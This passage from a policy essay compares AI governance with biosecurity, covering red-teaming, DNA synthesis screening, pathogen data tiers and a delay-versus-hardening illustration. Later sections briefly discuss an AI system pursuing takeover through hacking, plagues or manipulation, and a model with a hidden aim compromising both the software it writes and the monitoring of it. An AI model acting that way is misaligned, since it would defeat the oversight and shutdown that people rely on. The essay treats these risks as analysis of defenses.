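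Making tools available also does little for an organization with nobody to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want friendly experts to use AI to attack these organizations' systems and find the weak points, a practice called red-teaming. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. These measures go well beyond leaving information open, and they need funding.

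OpenAI keeps the aim of equipping defenders but drops much of the openness. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a companion to its biodefense plan, promises to "democratize" cyber defense with AI. The company is more selective in biology. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, which it offers for biodefense through what it calls trusted access. Government laboratories, public health agencies, universities and companies can qualify if they have the right expertise and safeguards. OpenAI monitors their use and can narrow or withdraw their access. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research as defined in President Trump's executive order of May 2025.

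This policy restricts access in order to help defenders, and it avoids the worst problem with openness, which is that attackers can read what defenders read. But it works only if OpenAI can tell in advance who the defenders are. A small laboratory in a poor country, where a new disease may well appear first, could find it hard to qualify. In 2003, SARS researchers anywhere could start work as soon as the genome was online, without applying to anybody. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a policy that keeps its models both closed and in use. That is a reason to want outside evidence that the policy works, though not a reason to reject it. Buterin is closer to the 2006 committee, since he wants vaccines and diagnostic tools to be open source so that people can check them and make them locally.

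### General capacity helps whatever the source of harm

The 2006 committee noted that many tools for fighting natural outbreaks would also work against a deliberate one. Arguments about AI use a premise that is in places almost identical, because they are often about biology. OpenAI defines biological threats to include natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse, and its plan covers sequencing to spot unusual pathogens, better diagnostic tests, cleaner indoor air and respirators. The company plans to measure whether AI improves any of these, but has promised more than it has yet shown. It also acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, factories and clinics, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed.

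Narayanan and Kapoor start from the steps a biological attacker must complete. AI may make information easier to get, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. Governments can act on those steps now. They can require synthesis screening, in which companies check both the order and the customer before supplying synthetic DNA or RNA. They can also track dangerous materials, and look for gaps in the controls by asking trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures would help even against an attacker who never used AI.

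Several of these measures are restrictions. Synthesis screening limits who can obtain certain DNA, and it burdens DNA companies and their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It is slightly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. They propose controlling physical materials in preference to AI models, which is more defensible than a general preference for resilience over restriction.

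Buterin applies the premise to the most extreme case, an AI that tries to take over the world. He says it might do so by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Defenses against hacking, disease and manipulation would then protect people from the AI as well as from human attackers, and would be worth having even if no AI ever rebelled. But a plan to stop a superintelligence this way relies on another short list of threats. The 2006 committee's doubts about such lists apply especially here, because a system much cleverer than its opponents might find a method that nobody had thought of.

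The premise is easier to support for ordinary failures. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for AI in US critical infrastructure. They believe operators there are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. An electric utility that can keep running when its software fails is better off whether the cause was an attack, a faulty model or a bad update.

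### Why resilience gets neglected

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have spent less on resilience than its usefulness would suggest because so many institutions have to cooperate. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must work together, and somebody must run early warning systems and get the warnings to hospitals and local governments. In the United States, each step gives someone a chance to block or delay the work. They point out that the federal government has done little even on policies supported by people who disagree about AI's dangers, such as requiring audits or protecting safety researchers from lawsuits.

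Restriction is simpler than resilience because a president can often order it alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive branch wide powers over industry. It also places the burden on the companies whose products create the risk, which many people find fair. Narayanan and Kapoor see the appeal but consider restriction brittle, because one discovery that made powerful models much cheaper to train could defeat the controls, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defenses.

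Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation fits the biosecurity record but weakens their recommendation. If the United States is bad at the ordinary work of funding and coordination, it will probably be bad at resilience too, and calling that work "normal" does not make it likely to happen. They answer that government has to get better at it anyway, because future technologies will raise the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues have since made repairing institutions part of STABL's research program, alongside testing whether AI can automate AI research, which would leave those institutions less time to adapt.

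## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, co-chair of the 2006 committee, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot's answers about biological weapons alarmed him, partly because they went beyond what he had thought to ask. The company added safeguards that he considered insufficient, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so outsiders cannot check his judgment. Skeptics reply that chatbots present information already on the internet, and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on experience.

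Relman has also spoken recently about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognize these organisms. Stanford Health Policy's *The Possible Peril of Engineered 'Mirror Life'* (2025) reports that at a Stanford forum, he and the law professor Hank Greely both thought an international group, such as the United Nations, could oversee research and rules in this area. Greely doubted that governments currently trust each other enough for binding law. The 2006 committee saw no prospect of a global regulator, and there still isn't one, but Relman now sees a role for one, at least for mirror life.

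### New limits on data and DNA

Other biosecurity experts want to limit the data that AI models learn from. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data while keeping almost all other data open, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) work out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which defines five "Biosecurity Data Levels".

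Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on properties such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics, and level 3 covers data on properties such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the known natural forms. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would run their code inside a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, estimates that the tiers would restrict about 1 percent of data.

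A dataset's tier depends on what a model could learn to do from it, not on whether a pathogen's name appears on a list. The 2006 committee asked for something similar in its second recommendation. Some early evidence suggests the approach could work. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus tasks when their developers left out virus data. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will fare from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the upper tiers would protect. If that becomes common, they will have to redraw the tiers.

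Synthesis screening has wider support. On June 3, 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening of DNA orders in an open letter, which the trade magazine GEN reprinted as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House adopted part of this proposal on November 5. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening system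 has authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on *Science* magazine's coverage, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University both see gaps in the policy. Gronvall's position is very close to that of the 2006 report. She thinks screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

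Most of these controls are largely compatible with the 2006 report, whose web of protection already included restrictions. Synthesis screening limits access to a material while leaving scientists free to publish. The data tiers are harder to reconcile with the committee's advice because they limit information. But the committee never managed to define its exceptions to openness, and the tiers are a serious attempt to do so. They would also have allowed the rapid data sharing that helped against SARS, since Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

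One of the committee's premises has also weakened. In 2006 a dataset was little use to someone who could not interpret it, but an AI model trained on the same data may do some of the interpreting. This is a reason to restrict particular data, but not to retreat from openness in general. The July 2026 funding policy departs further from the committee's advice. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, described some categories of research as "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

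### Attack may outrun defense in biology

The case for resilience depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. They often have in computer security, but it may be harder in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, concluded that biology currently favors the attacker. Defenders' one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, and that could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI design tools may improve exponentially, while the physical infrastructure of defense will not.

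But attackers face physical constraints too. The New York Times cites research, some of it backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but gave little help with the full range of tasks needed to build a virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compares the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He worries more about experienced people who use AI, so the evidence about novices is only partly reassuring.

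*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) emphasizes that AI can also help defenders. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs (Owens, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But as with the COVID-19 vaccines, faster design will not help much until testing and manufacturing also speed up.

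This difference weakens the case for openness more than the case for resilience. If a vaccine may arrive too late, respirators, cleaner indoor air and early detection matter more. A respirator can protect its wearer before anyone has identified the pathogen, but somebody has to manufacture and distribute it in advance, and AI does little to shorten that work.

### DNA has to be made, but a model can be copied

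The 2006 committee doubted that governments could control biology the way they control nuclear materials. DNA synthesis has turned out to be a partial exception, because most laboratories order their DNA from a supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, describes synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint. Its goals for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

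Meeting those goals could still leave up to a fifth of providers without full screening, and an attacker would look for one of them. Joshua and colleagues therefore want policies to leave would-be attackers unsure which providers are lax, which adds a little secrecy to an otherwise open market. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if the United States makes it a condition of selling to US customers.

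Screening has the weakness that the committee identified in lists, because most screening software compares orders with known dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes how researchers found that protein-design software could produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, and then developed a fix. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls static lists "insufficient" for a world in which people can easily design new organisms. The November policy assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to maintain both a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, and screening will remain a chokepoint only as long as someone keeps both up to date.

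AI's nearest equivalent to DNA and other biological materials is the supply of advanced chips, but chip controls do little about a model that people have already copied. This matters less for biological misuse, because controls on materials still work when a model can't be recalled. Attacks on software need no such materials, so once a capable hacking model is public, most of the remaining protection has to come from repairs and upgrades that make the targets harder to attack. The comparison with biosecurity therefore supports different policies for different uses of AI.

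### Institutions may be too slow

Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s. But verified screening will not be fully mandatory, even for federally funded scientists, until 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. NTI notes that NIST's new duties depend on available funding, and that the policy requires a review only every four years.

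Leading AI models change several times within such a review period. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that progress in AI and biology is outpacing governance, and government capacity has been shrinking. The New York Times reports that federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half in a year. Several senior biosecurity officials also left the executive branch in 2025 and were not replaced.

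This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on government, but it does not favor restriction over resilience. Synthesis screening is a restriction, and it still took decades. Export controls and licensing rules also need expert staff and regular revision. General defenses have an advantage because they do not have to keep pace with every new model. A hospital that can work from paper records during an outage does not need a new plan whenever a company releases better software. Private groups can also react faster than agencies, as the researchers did when they fixed the screening software. But the hospital's preparations still need funding, and the record since 2006 gives little reason to expect that funding to be steady.

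### When the AI system is the adversary

The 2006 committee was concerned with natural outbreaks and human attackers. A virus can evolve, but it cannot study a hospital's defenses and plan around them, as a capable AI system might. RAND's 2026 strategy for AI-assisted biological attacks relies on deterrence for state weapons programs, which are hard to block but are run by states with a lot to lose. Deterrence may not work against an AI system, because nobody knows what, if anything, it would fear losing.

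Defenders' growing use of AI creates another problem. If the same model writes an electric utility's software and monitors its network for intruders, a hidden fault or aim in the model could compromise both the software and the monitoring at once. The committee's overlapping measures were supposed to cover for one another, which they cannot do if they all fail for the same reason.

Buterin argues in response that defenses against hacking, disease and manipulation work no matter who the attacker is. He is partly right. A DNA supplier's screening would also apply to orders placed by an AI system, and a switch that only a person can throw does not depend on software. Defenders can also keep some systems independent of AI, or use models from different developers, although models trained in similar ways may share faults.

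These defenses limit the damage that a hostile system could do, but they do not reveal whether a system is hostile or make it less so. That requires testing the systems, monitoring what they do and keeping the ability to shut them down. The comparison is weakest here. The 2006 report offers little guidance on this because none of the tools it recommended could pursue aims of its own.

### An illustration: how delay and hardening combine

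The value of a restriction depends on what defenders do with the time it gives them. Suppose a developer builds a model with a dangerous new capability, and restrictions keep it out of wide circulation for 3 months. If hardening begins the day the model is built and takes 24 months, society is exposed for the remaining 21. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the effect of changing each one separately and then both together.

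| Delay before wide access | Time to harden | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 12 months | Never finished | From month 12 onward |

Each extra month of delay reduces the exposure by a month, and so does each month cut from the time hardening takes. In the last row, however, a year of delay only moves the start of the exposure from month 0 to month 12. A year without attacks is still worth having, but the harm then arrives as it would have without the delay. Starting to harden a year before the capability exists would help as much as a year of delay, without restricting anyone.

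The illustration simplifies real exposure. A browser company may finish its defenses in a week and a rural hospital in five years, and partial protection is better than none. The illustration also assumes that the model's developer and anyone else with early access can be trusted. But it shows the importance of Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that public models trail the frontier by at most a few months. If they are right, restricting models will not by itself allow enough time to build defenses that take years.

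Anthropic and OpenAI provided a real case on December 5, 2026. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. Both companies have moved up their own switch to newer US standards to the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards.

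Withholding the methods provides the delay, and switching standards provides the hardening. Hardening takes about seven months for a company that finishes by the end of June 2027, but an organization with old equipment and few technicians may need years. Nobody knows how long the delay will last, but two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored if only the old cryptography kept them secret.

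Secrecy hurts defenders here, as the 2006 committee would have expected, because administrators do not know which systems to replace first. But the newer standards are public, so administrators can install the replacement without learning how the attack works. This is rarely possible in biology, since a vaccine designer usually has to know a good deal about the pathogen. The case also supports the committee's argument for general capacity. US officials adopted the newer standards to protect against future quantum computers, and the standards now also protect against weaknesses that AI found first.

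### Building now or waiting for a trigger

Two strategies published in August 2026 combine restriction with resilience. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call theirs "deterrence by resilience", on the theory that adversaries are less likely to attack if they expect to fail. They conclude that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks, much as the 2006 committee placed biology between the two. Their proposals include mandatory safety tests for advanced AI models, limits on access to high-risk data, nationwide monitoring for known and novel pathogens, and reserve manufacturing capacity for emergencies. They would regulate models using both compute thresholds, which have already become less useful, and thresholds for biological capability.

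RAND's strategy is narrower. According to ScholarPeer, it considers only events about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. Its nine defenses limit access to information and materials, monitor for signs of misuse, and deter attackers. A lone attacker may be easy to block, while a state program mostly has to be deterred. Owens points out that the strategy treats even public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. The Belfer strategy is closer to the 2006 report because it also plans for recovery from a successful attack.

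In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies committee recommended a more conditional "if-then" strategy. If scientists collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for the capability it might give AI models, and if that capability appears, they should watch for the harmful outputs it makes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of this strategy because it avoids burdening researchers over dangers that may never arise. It also suits the field today, since the committee found that no existing AI tool could design an entirely new virus.

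Later in 2025, only months after that finding, Brian Hie of Stanford used the AI model Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria, according to The New York Times. A virus that attacks bacteria is far simpler than one that could cause a human pandemic, so the dangerous condition had not been met. But the episode shows that the event a committee was supposed to watch for may come soon after its assessment.

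An if-then strategy works best for measures that officials can impose quickly, such as restricting a new dataset, and badly for anything slow to build. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's defenses need more than four years. If work on a four-year defense began only when a dangerous capability appeared, and restrictions delayed wide access by three months, the exposure would last 45 months. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's strategy, told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building layered defenses before it does.

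Building defenses early risks wasting money on a threat that never comes. That risk is smaller for disease monitoring and adaptable vaccines, which are also useful against natural outbreaks. The case for waiting is stronger for narrow restrictions, which slow research and offer few other benefits. But someone still has to decide when the condition for imposing them has been met, and in the bird flu dispute, the government's advisory board reversed itself within four months.
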